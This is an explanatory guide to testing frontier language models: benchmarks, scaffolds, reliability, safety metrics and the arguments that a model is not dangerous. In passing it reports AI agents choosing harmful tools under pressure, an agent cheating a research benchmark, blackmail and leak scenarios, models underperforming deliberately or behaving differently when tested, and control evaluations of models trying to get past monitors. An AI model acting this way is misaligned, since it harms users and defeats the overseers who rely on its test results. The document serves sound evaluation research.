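# Choosing and building capability tests for frontier language models

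## What happens when a language model is tested?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Further training turns it into a system that can answer questions, write software and operate a computer. Nobody programs these abilities in one by one, so even the company that built a model does not know in advance everything it can do. People find out by giving the model tasks and recording how it does. Companies use the results to compare models and decide whether to release them. Governments and outside researchers use them to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester helps it do its best.

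Testing a language model is like giving a school exam, but the score also depends on many things besides the model. A small programming task shows why.

### One task from start to finish

Vuls is a free program that scans computers for known security holes. Its developers once added a feature that lists the applications installed on a Mac. SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used collection of programming tasks, uses that change as a test. The model receives the code from before the change and a description of the feature, and has to write the feature itself. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) audited and repaired the whole collection in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, and the vuls task is one of their examples.

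The tester first chooses a model version, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and a reasoning effort, which governs how much reasoning the model writes before it acts. The tester then gives the model a text called the prompt, which here contains a problem statement, a list of requirements and the names of any new functions.

A model on its own only produces text. To work on code, it needs an agent scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes a simple ReAct scaffold. The scaffold sends the model one message about its role and another with the task. The model replies with commentary and, usually, a tool call, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back. If a reply contains no tool call, the scaffold adds a line asking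 the model to continue. The loop repeats until the model finishes or the budget runs out. In the Institute's hacking exercises, the budget was 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For the vuls task, it is 50 minutes of work inside a container, a sealed-off environment that holds the code and the software needed to run it.

The grader is whatever decides whether an answer counts as correct. Here it is a program that applies the model's changes to a fresh copy of the code, adds tests the model never saw, and runs them. Some of these tests failed before the change and should now pass, and others passed before and should still pass. In one hidden test, the scanner cannot read the proper name of an application in a folder named Sample.app. The test passes only if the scanner lists the application as "Sample".

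The result for one task is a 1 or a 0, and the benchmark's score is the average over all *n* tasks:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

Opus 5 solved 638 of the 642 tasks in the repaired collection, or 99.4%. The last part of the test is the conclusion someone draws from that score, for example that Opus 5 is a better programmer than some other model.

### Changing one part and leaving the model alone

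In the original collection, no model solved the vuls task in any scaffold. The agents had instructions to keep application names as they found them, so some reported "Sample.app", which failed the hidden test. Vuls's own developers had removed the ".app" ending, but the prompt didn't include this requirement. Dan and colleagues added it to the prompt without changing the hidden test, and all five systems in their comparison then solved the task. The original results had made the task look too hard for frontier models because the prompt was incomplete.

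Changing the grader can have the same effect. In another task, a correct solution has to edit a settings file that the hidden tests also edit. The old grader could not reconcile the two sets of edits, so it recorded a failure. The repaired grader restores the file first, and the same solution passes. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost 44 runs to faults of this type.

The size of the scaffold's effect is less settled. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro under a standardized scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports an effect of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking on an older coding benchmark, and describes the effect as largest for weaker models. The gaps are mostly smaller on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, where three models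 were each run under three scaffolds. The best and worst scores differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. The gaps are probably smaller partly because a model that solves 96% of the tasks can gain at most 4 points from a better scaffold.

A developer's own scaffold does not always help, either. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on the software that runs language models, Opus 5 scored 75.5% with a simple shared scaffold and 69.8% with Claude Code, a difference of about three of the 53 tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) tested whether different scaffolds put the same models in the same order. They largely did on CORE-Bench Hard, with a reliability of 0.85, but on OnlineMind2Web the reliability was 0.15, with an uncertainty range from almost zero to 0.58. Nobody, then, has a general way to convert a score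 under one scaffold into a score under another.

Scores also depend on the computing resources available during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment in which engineers gave one Claude model the same scaffold and the same tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, and varied only the resources of the agent's machine. The score rose by 6 percentage points between the strictest and the most generous setting. Up to about three times the specified allowance, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and the score stayed within noise. Beyond that, agents began to succeed with methods that needed more resources, such as installing large software libraries that would have overwhelmed a smaller machine. The engineers advise scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the two setups are known to match.

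Taking tools away can lower a score by far more than that. According to *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 74% to 38% on a materials science benchmark when it lost access to its tools. Prompt wording matters less on simple tests, at least for recent models. Epoch AI tried different prompts and randomness settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 four-option science questions, and got average scores from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain. Its staff had more trouble with the companies that host models for paying users. Some hosts cut answers short, and one ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed about the same at all three levels.

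The scaffold does not necessarily account for most of a score. When Dan and colleagues analyzed the variation in results across nine model-scaffold combinations, the choice of task accounted for 32% of it, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the remainder was variation between runs. The model's share was low because the three models were close in ability, but the variation between runs makes a single attempt weak evidence.

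### Other formats

SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, scored in a fixed way, that people use to compare models. The vuls problem is an agent task, which the model works through over many steps, using tools and reacting to what they return. A benchmark can consist of agent tasks, like SWE-Bench Pro, or of plain questions, like GPQA-Diamond.

Other test formats involve people. In expert red teaming, specialists probe a model by hand, typically looking for ways round its safeguards or for dangerous behaviour that prepared questions would miss. An uplift study tests whether a model changes what people achieve by comparing people who do the same task with and without it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that uplift studies are closer to real use but introduce human variables that testers cannot standardize. It cites a RAND study of planning for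 biological attacks in which participants' expertise was more likely to affect their success than access to a language model.

### Who runs the tests

Developers do the most testing and start the earliest. According to *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from the RLHF Book on how models are trained and measured, they use benchmark scores to choose training data, settings and the version to release. They can test unfinished versions and know how each one was made. They also have a commercial interest in the results, which is the usual argument for having someone else test the models as well.

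Several governments have set up institutes to test models. The UK AI Security Institute is a directorate of the British science and technology department, and much of its work is testing models before release, by invitation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, stress that the Institute has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. That goodwill looked uncertain in September, when Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the Institute would not get to test new models from either company.

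The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It evaluates frontier models in partnership with American developers, and in January 2026 it drew on that work for a voluntary draft guide to benchmark testing, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. CAISI may since have changed its name, since the UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence among its partners.

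Independent testers range from groups that use a model on the same terms as any customer, as Epoch AI often does, to groups that the developer gives early access. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), early access until recently usually meant access to the final version of the model shortly before its public release. Apollo, itself a testing organisation, objects that a company may use a model internally long before then, and that some of the gravest risks could arise in those months.

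In the autumn of 2026, some companies began to change the terms for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promised them access comparable to an employee's, so that they could observe models during training and question staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) then announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work on such terms. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning behind those conclusions on trust.

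### From sentences to software projects

Benchmarks are older than language models and have influenced AI research before. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two examples. Poor results on a 1987 speech transcription test by DARPA, the US defence research agency, helped dry up funding for AI. In 2012, a neural network revived interest when it beat every rival on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Early tests for language models were simple. GLUE, a leading benchmark in 2019, tested whether a model could recognise a grammatical sentence, tell a positive text from a negative one, or see that two sentences meant the same thing. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU, which tested knowledge with roughly 16,000 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from law to medicine. Google's BIG-Bench followed in 2022 with a mixed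 collection of tasks that included simple logic and code editing.

From 2023, SWE-bench tested whether models could fix real faults in real software, and agent tasks gradually became the main kind of test. Each stage of testing ended in much the same way, with the best models scoring so high that the test no longer separated them (saturation). SWE-Bench Pro was created because models had saturated an earlier test, and leading systems now solve about 99% of the tasks in the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro. Scores from earlier stages are best read as a historical record of what a particular model did in a particular setup, often with far weaker scaffolds and smaller budgets than testers use today.

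### From a score to a claim

Opus 5, running in Claude Code with 50 minutes per task, solved 638 of 642 tasks. Inferring from this score that Opus 5 can do a software engineer's job requires further assumptions. The tasks have to resemble the job, which is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. The grader has to accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones. The model also has to have worked the answers out. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting off the internet in their test stops a model from looking up solutions, but that a model may have memorized some of them in training, because they were public before these models existed.

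*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a joint guide from the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells testers to define precisely what they want to measure before they run anything. That definition limits what they may claim afterwards. A tester who set out to measure skill at repairing existing code in three or four programming languages should not report a result about "engineering".

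A claim that a model *cannot* do something assumes that it made a proper attempt under good conditions. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, computing budget and extra training that bring out a model's ability. The UK AI Security Institute ran nine models on 71 hacking exercises, ten times each, and analysed the logs of all 6,390 attempts. In about 30% of its attempts, one model did almost nothing except refuse, often hundreds of times in a row. A success rate counts these attempts as failures, the same as attempts in which a model tried but lacked the skill. The Institute concluded that it could not say whether the model could solve those exercises.

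The claim that a model is safe to release is even harder to support with a test score. Suppose a model correctly answers difficult questions about viruses. CSET observes that this doesn't show how easily a person could find the same information elsewhere, or whether getting it from a model changes what a malicious person could do. A release decision also requires knowing who will have access and how well the safeguards hold, and deciding how much risk is acceptable, which no test can measure. A low score doesn't establish that a model is safe either. The model that kept refusing the hacking exercises might look harmless from its score, but the test didn't measure what it could do for a user who found a way past its refusals.

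## How does a test of ability differ from a test of safety?

A capability test measures what a model can do. For the model that kept refusing the hacking exercises, that means whether it could solve them if it tried. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when nothing pushes it towards its best or worst, such as how often this one refuses. A safeguard test checks whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse of a deployed system, including whether this model's refusals would hold if a criminal used it through the company's website.

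### The model, the user and the costly mistake

| | Capability test | Propensity test | Safeguard test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version of the model | Before safety guardrails, with tools and extra training | The version people will use, with its usual instructions | The whole deployed system, with its filters and monitoring |
| Who plays the user | An expert who helps the model succeed | An ordinary user or employer | An attacker looking for a way through |
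| Bad result | The model succeeds at a dangerous task | The model takes a harmful option when a harmless one was available | Harmful help reaches the attacker |
| Costlier error | Missing an ability | Missing a rare bad habit | Missing a way through |

The timing in the first column follows the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The Forum wants testers to have a particular attacker in mind, such as someone who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to train it much further, rather than one with unlimited resources. In a safety test, missing a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating the model because the developer may then leave out protections that the model needs, whereas overestimation is the more harmful error for a firm choosing a coding assistant. *Evaluated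 Properties*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, similarly distinguishes tests for dangerous abilities, which are meant to find an upper bound on what the model can do, from other capability tests, which often give the model only the help it will have in real use.

The Forum recommends repeating safeguard tests whenever the developer trains the model further, changes the protections or adds a tool. A system that refused everything would never give harmful help, so safeguard tests also need to count the harmless requests that a system blocks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models and found that those better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too.

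Tests of monitoring can go wrong in the same way. In the R-Judge benchmark, a model labels 571 records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. It gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.69, ahead of five of the 21 models it compares.

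### Measuring a tendency

To measure a tendency, a tester has to give the model a choice that doesn't depend on skill. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a task, such as getting access to some logs, and two simulated tools for it. The instructions said that both tools would do the job, but described the harmful consequences of using one of them. The safe tool then returned an error every time, while new messages added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. The score reflects how often the agent chose the harmful tool.

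Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tool had an alarming name, and 59.3% when the researchers gave the tool a harmless name but kept the warnings. Sehwag and colleagues infer that some models react to alarming words more than to consequences. Strictly speaking, only the runs without added pressure measure a propensity, and the others show how far pressure shifts it. The safe tool never works, so the agent in effect chooses between breaking a rule and failing at its task. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often these models would misbehave in ordinary work.

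Tendencies also need different mathematics from abilities. A standard model of test results gives the probability of success as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. More ability always helps. A tendency can be too strong as well as too weak, so Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply two such curves:

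P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the task, and A scales the peak to 1. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a model that prefers red things to blue ones and has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice, but if the blue pot holds $200, the same preference may do no harm. When u goes to infinity, no amount of the tendency is too much, and the formula becomes the one for ability. In their experiments on six families of models, ability and tendency together predicted behaviour better than either alone.

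### One success in ten, or ten out of ten

The purpose of a test also determines how to add up repeated attempts. Suppose that a model succeeds on any one attempt with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. Then over k attempts:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

P(all succeed) = pᵏ

The first formula suits a patient attacker, who can try ten times and keep the one attempt that works. With p = 0.1 and k = 10, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though a score of 10% looks weak on a leaderboard. This assumes that the attacker can recognise a success and that the account stays open for all ten attempts.

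Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, suits an assistant that must be dependable. If a shop hands an agent ten refunds and the agent gets each one right with probability 0.9, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Pass@k measures the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Real attempts are often not independent, and this can change the result substantially. Suppose two models both score 10% on a set of tasks. One solves each task one time in ten, while the other always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never the rest. After ten attempts at each task, the first has solved about 65% of them at least once, and the second still only 10%. A tester should therefore estimate p for each task, apply the formula, and then average over the tasks, because putting the overall average into the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

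Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective alongside capability in its draft guide to benchmark testing. The researchers point out that an agent that succeeds at a task 70% of the time may fail on any given attempt. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, its owner can find those tasks and deal with them, but this isn't possible if the failures change from run to run. The researchers add that 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks the work but inadequate when the agent acts alone.

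The researchers divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with a reworded request or a broken tool, and predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail. Safety, the fourth part, covers only how often the agent breaks its operating rules and how much harm results.

The study behind the comment, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, now covers 15 models. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. For the consistency of outcomes they use

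consistency = average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task on which all five runs succeed scores 1, and so does one on which all five fail. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that never solves anything is perfectly consistent, which is why the measure says something that accuracy does not.

Overall reliability rose only a little over 24 months of model releases to mid-2026. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to approach a task. Most models handled broken tools well, but they differed widely in how well they handled rewording. Two benchmarks with one scaffold each are a narrow basis for a claim about the whole industry. The overall score also depends on the researchers' decision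 to weight consistency, robustness and predictability equally.

### How much testing rare behaviour needs

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately leave safety out of that average. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would have a good average. It may also pass a fairly long test, so a tester could miss the danger.

Suppose that the true rate of bad behaviour is q. The chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound after a clean test, the tester looks for the highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

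(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, almost exactly −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 10,000 incidents in a million conversations. Showing that a behaviour occurs less than once in a million conversations takes about three million clean trials. Rabanser and colleagues mention that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Supporting that target by testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe. Safety-critical industries also study how failures could arise. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, models thousands of ways a reactor can fail.

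The bound applies only to situations like those in the sample. Three hundred rewordings of one scenario are not 300 independent trials, and a clean record in customer service is weak evidence of how the model behaves with access to a bank's servers. A model that can tell it is being tested may also behave differently outside the test. The bound is close to useless for safeguards, because attackers search for a request that works rather than picking requests at random, so a safeguard tester has to search too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and calls for sounder probabilistic metrics and the methods of established risk management.

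### Do safety scores just measure ability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), by a group led by the Center for AI Safety, argued that many benchmarks presented as tests of safety actually measured capability. The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the benchmarks along which the models differed most. It captured 70.8% of the variation between the chat models, and they used each model's value on it as that model's capability score.

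Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and compared that ranking with the ranking by capability. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 100% when two rankings agree completely, around 0 when they are unrelated and −100% when one reverses the other. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%, and Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low.

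| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes | −37% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −31% |
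| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlated strongly with capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the paper calls safetywashing. ETHICS tests a model's knowledge of what is right, while the sycophancy benchmark tests its behavior, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each benchmark's correlation with capability. The distinction is hard to apply to TruthfulQA, for example. CeSIA notes that a truthful answer requires both knowledge and honesty, so a model can become more truthful just by learning more.

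How far a test measures something other than ability can depend on the formula used to score it. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, with two formulas on the same questions. The Brier score correlated 95.5% with accuracy, while root-mean-square calibration error correlated only 20.1%. The Brier score improves when a model answers more questions correctly, as well as when its confidence better matches its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues use a Brier score to measure predictability, one part of reliability, so some of the improvement they found in predictability probably comes from higher accuracy.

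Readers objected in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' post summarising the study. One argued that the correlations reflect the history of AI as much as the benchmarks themselves. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two would rise together even if neither caused the other. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the correlation for WMDP could turn positive. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by including more models with heavy safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the choice of models and don't establish a cause, but defended them as a practical first step towards finding which safety problems will persist as models grow.

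A benchmark can measure safety even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. For example, more knowledgeable models may spread fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues accept this, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that greater capability alone won't solve. That advice is about research priorities. A hospital choosing between two models still wants to know which one is more truthful, even if it is more truthful only because it is more capable.

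Later studies partly support the 2024 findings. Across 56 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. More capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The overall pattern held for models from before and after October 2024. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that a single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation on eight safety benchmarks and three factors explained 77%, so a single "safety score" would hide much of how these models differ. One of the three factors mostly reflected how strictly models refused requests.

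The relation between ability and safety is less clear for agents. Wang and colleagues measured knowledge with MMLU and GPQA and compared it with how up to 22 models behaved. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at ordinary customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they added newer models to reach about 40, the last two correlations moved to −0.16 and 0.34, though chance could explain both changes. Two safety benchmarks had at first seemed to trade off against each other, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18. Correlations from a couple of dozen models, including those from 2024, are therefore best treated as rough and measured again on current models before anyone relies on them.

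### Where the categories blur

A transcript, the full record of what an agent did, can reveal both skill and rule-breaking. CeSIA cites a run of RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research tasks, in which an agent built on OpenAI's o1 cheated instead of solving the problem. The run is evidence about the agent's tendencies, but it doesn't show whether the agent could have solved the problem honestly. If a grader records only a 0, a reader will mistake the cheating for a lack of skill.

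A safety test can also end up measuring ability. Rabanser and colleagues had a language model check τ-bench transcripts for violations such as unauthorised changes and skipped identity checks. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. They count this under safety but attribute it to the difficulty of exact arithmetic, so an agent could improve its safety score by getting better at arithmetic. That improvement would not stop an agent from skipping an identity check to finish sooner.

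The safety score on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, is 1 minus the average share of each task's criteria that the agent meets. A model that tries to do harm and fails can therefore score as well as a model that refuses. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of 18 models, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score, 0.89, and the second-lowest score on GPQA. Low ability can't be the whole explanation, because the model with the lowest GPQA score, Mistral-Nemo, got only 0.35 for safety. AgentHarm's software records refusals separately from this score, so reporting both numbers gives readers a better chance of distinguishing models that refuse from models that try and fail.

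Control evaluations deliberately combine the categories. They test whether protections hold when the model tries to get round them, and CeSIA recommends pushing the model towards its greatest capability and its worst propensity at once. If the model fails to reach the target data, the testers need to find out why. If a monitor caught a skilful attempt, the test has shown that the monitor can catch such attempts. But if the model failed because it lacked the skill, the result may not hold for a more capable model.

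## Which kind of test suits which decision?

A test score that is good enough for choosing a coding assistant can be nearly useless for deciding whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The tester therefore has to identify the decision the test will inform first, because it determines which test is worth running and how strong a conclusion the result can support.

| Decision | Suitable tests | Cost and speed | Strongest conclusion | Common misuse |
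| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking progress | Benchmarks, run in the same way on every model | Cheap to run; hours to days | Newer models do better on tasks of this kind | Treating a rise on one benchmark as a rise in general ability |
| Choosing a model for a job | Benchmarks for a shortlist, then a trial on the buyer's own work | Moderate; days to weeks | This model does this job best for these users | Buying whatever tops a public leaderboard |
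| Ruling out a dangerous ability | Comparison with a safe model, tests of key skills, uplift studies | From days of automated testing to a year's work and about $2 million | The model adds little to what a particular kind of attacker could already do | Treating "no significant effect" as proof of safety |
| Judging safeguards | Expert and automated attacks on the whole deployed system | Expensive in expert time or computing; weeks, then continuing after release | Attackers with a stated skill and budget did not get through | Counting blocked requests instead of searching for ones that get through |
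| Meeting a legal duty | Whatever the rules require, with records | The cost of those tests plus documentation | The developer did the testing that the rules require | Presenting compliance as evidence that a model is safe |

Benchmarks are cheap to run but often expensive to build. METR (2026) puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research tasks, at $2.9 million, and that of the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million. A 153-person laboratory trial that METR helped the research group Active Site run cost $1.9 million. Testers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but METR points out that models tend to beat benchmarks within months, which reduces this advantage. Time is a harder constraint than money, because the trial occupied four people for more than a year, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

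### Tracking progress and choosing a model

The choice of benchmark can determine whether a new model looks better than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores on two tests of health conversations. On HealthBench, the flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.0 and its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 56.5. On HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' use of a model, Sol scored 60.5 and GPT-5.5 scored 51.8. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is close to the point where noise hides any further gains, and recommends HealthBench Professional for tracking the best models.

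A hospital choosing between these models needs more than either score. According to NIST, testing a model by itself cannot account for what people expect from it or how they interpret its answers. That requires field testing, in which people use the system under roughly realistic conditions. NIST's ARIA 0.1 pilot combined model testing, red teaming and field testing, and collected both expert judgements and users' impressions (NIST, 2025).

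OpenAI has a cheaper way to approximate real use, which it calls deployment simulation. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow such use of their data, and had Sol write a new final reply to each. An automatic grader then looked for replies that broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's replies would break its harassment policy. To check the method, it also simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real record. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2. The requests are realistic, but users wrote them to the older model, so the simulation will miss any change in what people ask for once they have Sol.

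Buyers can also build a test from their own work. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes testing several models as advisers to house buyers to see whether they steered people towards different areas based on race. The Alliance's automated scoring missed invented facts and broken prompt templates, which staff found only by reading the raw data. NIST published a draft method for tests of this kind in August 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains the method's four stages, which lead to an assessment built around an organisation's own objectives.

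### NIST's draft guide to benchmark testing

NIST AI 800-2, the draft guide that CAISI issued in January 2026, also starts with objectives. Under Practice 1.1, evaluators define their objective, which includes deciding whether they care about a model's typical behaviour or, as they may in a high-stakes risk assessment, the best or worst it can do. Under Practice 1.2, they choose benchmarks that meet that objective. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't serve every purpose, and the draft includes a table separating the questions that suit them from those that need other methods.

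The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the draft and sets out the main steps in choosing a benchmark. A benchmark might measure the ability of interest directly, relate to it only conceptually, or predict some later outcome. If it measures the ability directly, the evaluator should check that the questions cover the relevant range of tasks in a format that resembles real use. If the relation is only conceptual, the evaluator has to argue for it with the help of experts and a description of the threat or use. For example, a set of virology questions is at best conceptually related to the ability to help with an attack, so a score on it means little until someone has made that argument.

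The Network also advises reading individual questions, checking that they are neither too easy nor too hard, and finding out whether models could have seen them in training. The objective determines which mistakes matter most. The same hiring tool could suit an employer who never wants to overlook a strong candidate but not one who wants to keep weak candidates out.

Commenters mostly criticised what the draft leaves out. The Princeton University researchers who wanted reliability among the objectives also wanted it to influence the choice of benchmark. They prefer benchmarks that testers can run repeatedly with reworded requests and deliberate faults, and that record how confident the agent is. NFHA and 17 other civil society groups wanted testing for discrimination to be an explicit objective in fields such as housing, lending and employment. These tests would cover different answers to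 otherwise identical requests and unequal results for protected groups. The groups also called for human review, red teaming and field testing wherever the stakes are high. The Box Commons objected in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that the draft has no guidance on using results for certification or on when to repeat a test.

NIST deliberately limited the document to automated benchmarks and said at the time that it expected to write guidelines for other kinds of test. That answers the request for field testing better than it answers the other criticisms. An automated benchmark can measure both discrimination and reliability, but an evaluator who follows the draft could leave them out without noticing.

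NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026, and the Network's July guide still linked to the initial draft. The centre behind that draft, now called CAISSI, has moved on to uplift studies. In November it asked for comments on another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Recent NIST documents use "SI" to mean "Super Intelligence".

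### Three arguments that a model is not dangerous

Governments are also commissioning benchmarks of dangerous knowledge. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which Scale AI made to help US agencies judge the risk models pose in chemistry. A score on such a test can't settle a decision until someone explains how it relates to the risk. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three ways developers make this connection, from quick comparisons to large experiments. A model passes an assessment if the result supports the claim that its risk is low without safeguards, and a developer can often stop testing once the model passes one.

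In a relative assessment, the developer checks whether a new model is weaker than one it has already judged safe by running both on the same benchmarks, which usually takes days. If the new model scores consistently lower, it is probably no more dangerous. This assumes that the older model was safe, that benchmark scores rise and fall with the dangerous ability, and that both models got the same help. The developer can also argue that the new model matches an older one that was safe because of particular safeguards, provided the new model will have the same safeguards.

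A fail means only that the comparison doesn't show that the new model is safe. The model may be slightly better than the old one and still far from dangerous, and the Forum accepts modest gains when the safety margin is large. A pass can mislead if the new model can do something that the benchmarks don't test. For example, it might score lower on written biology questions but be able to interpret photographs of a failed experiment. The comparison is also unreliable if the low score came from refusals or deliberate underperformance. If the developer judged the old model safe two years ago, using the tools available then, that judgement may no longer hold even for the old model.

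In a bottleneck assessment, experts work out how an attack would unfold and identify a skill that attackers need but lack. Testers then check whether the model can supply that skill, using a version that rarely refuses and any tools a realistic attacker could obtain. This takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. If the model can't supply the skill, attackers should still be unable to carry out the attack, even if anyone could use the model. Developers often set the threshold at the level of a human expert, which assumes that a novice with less than expert help doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

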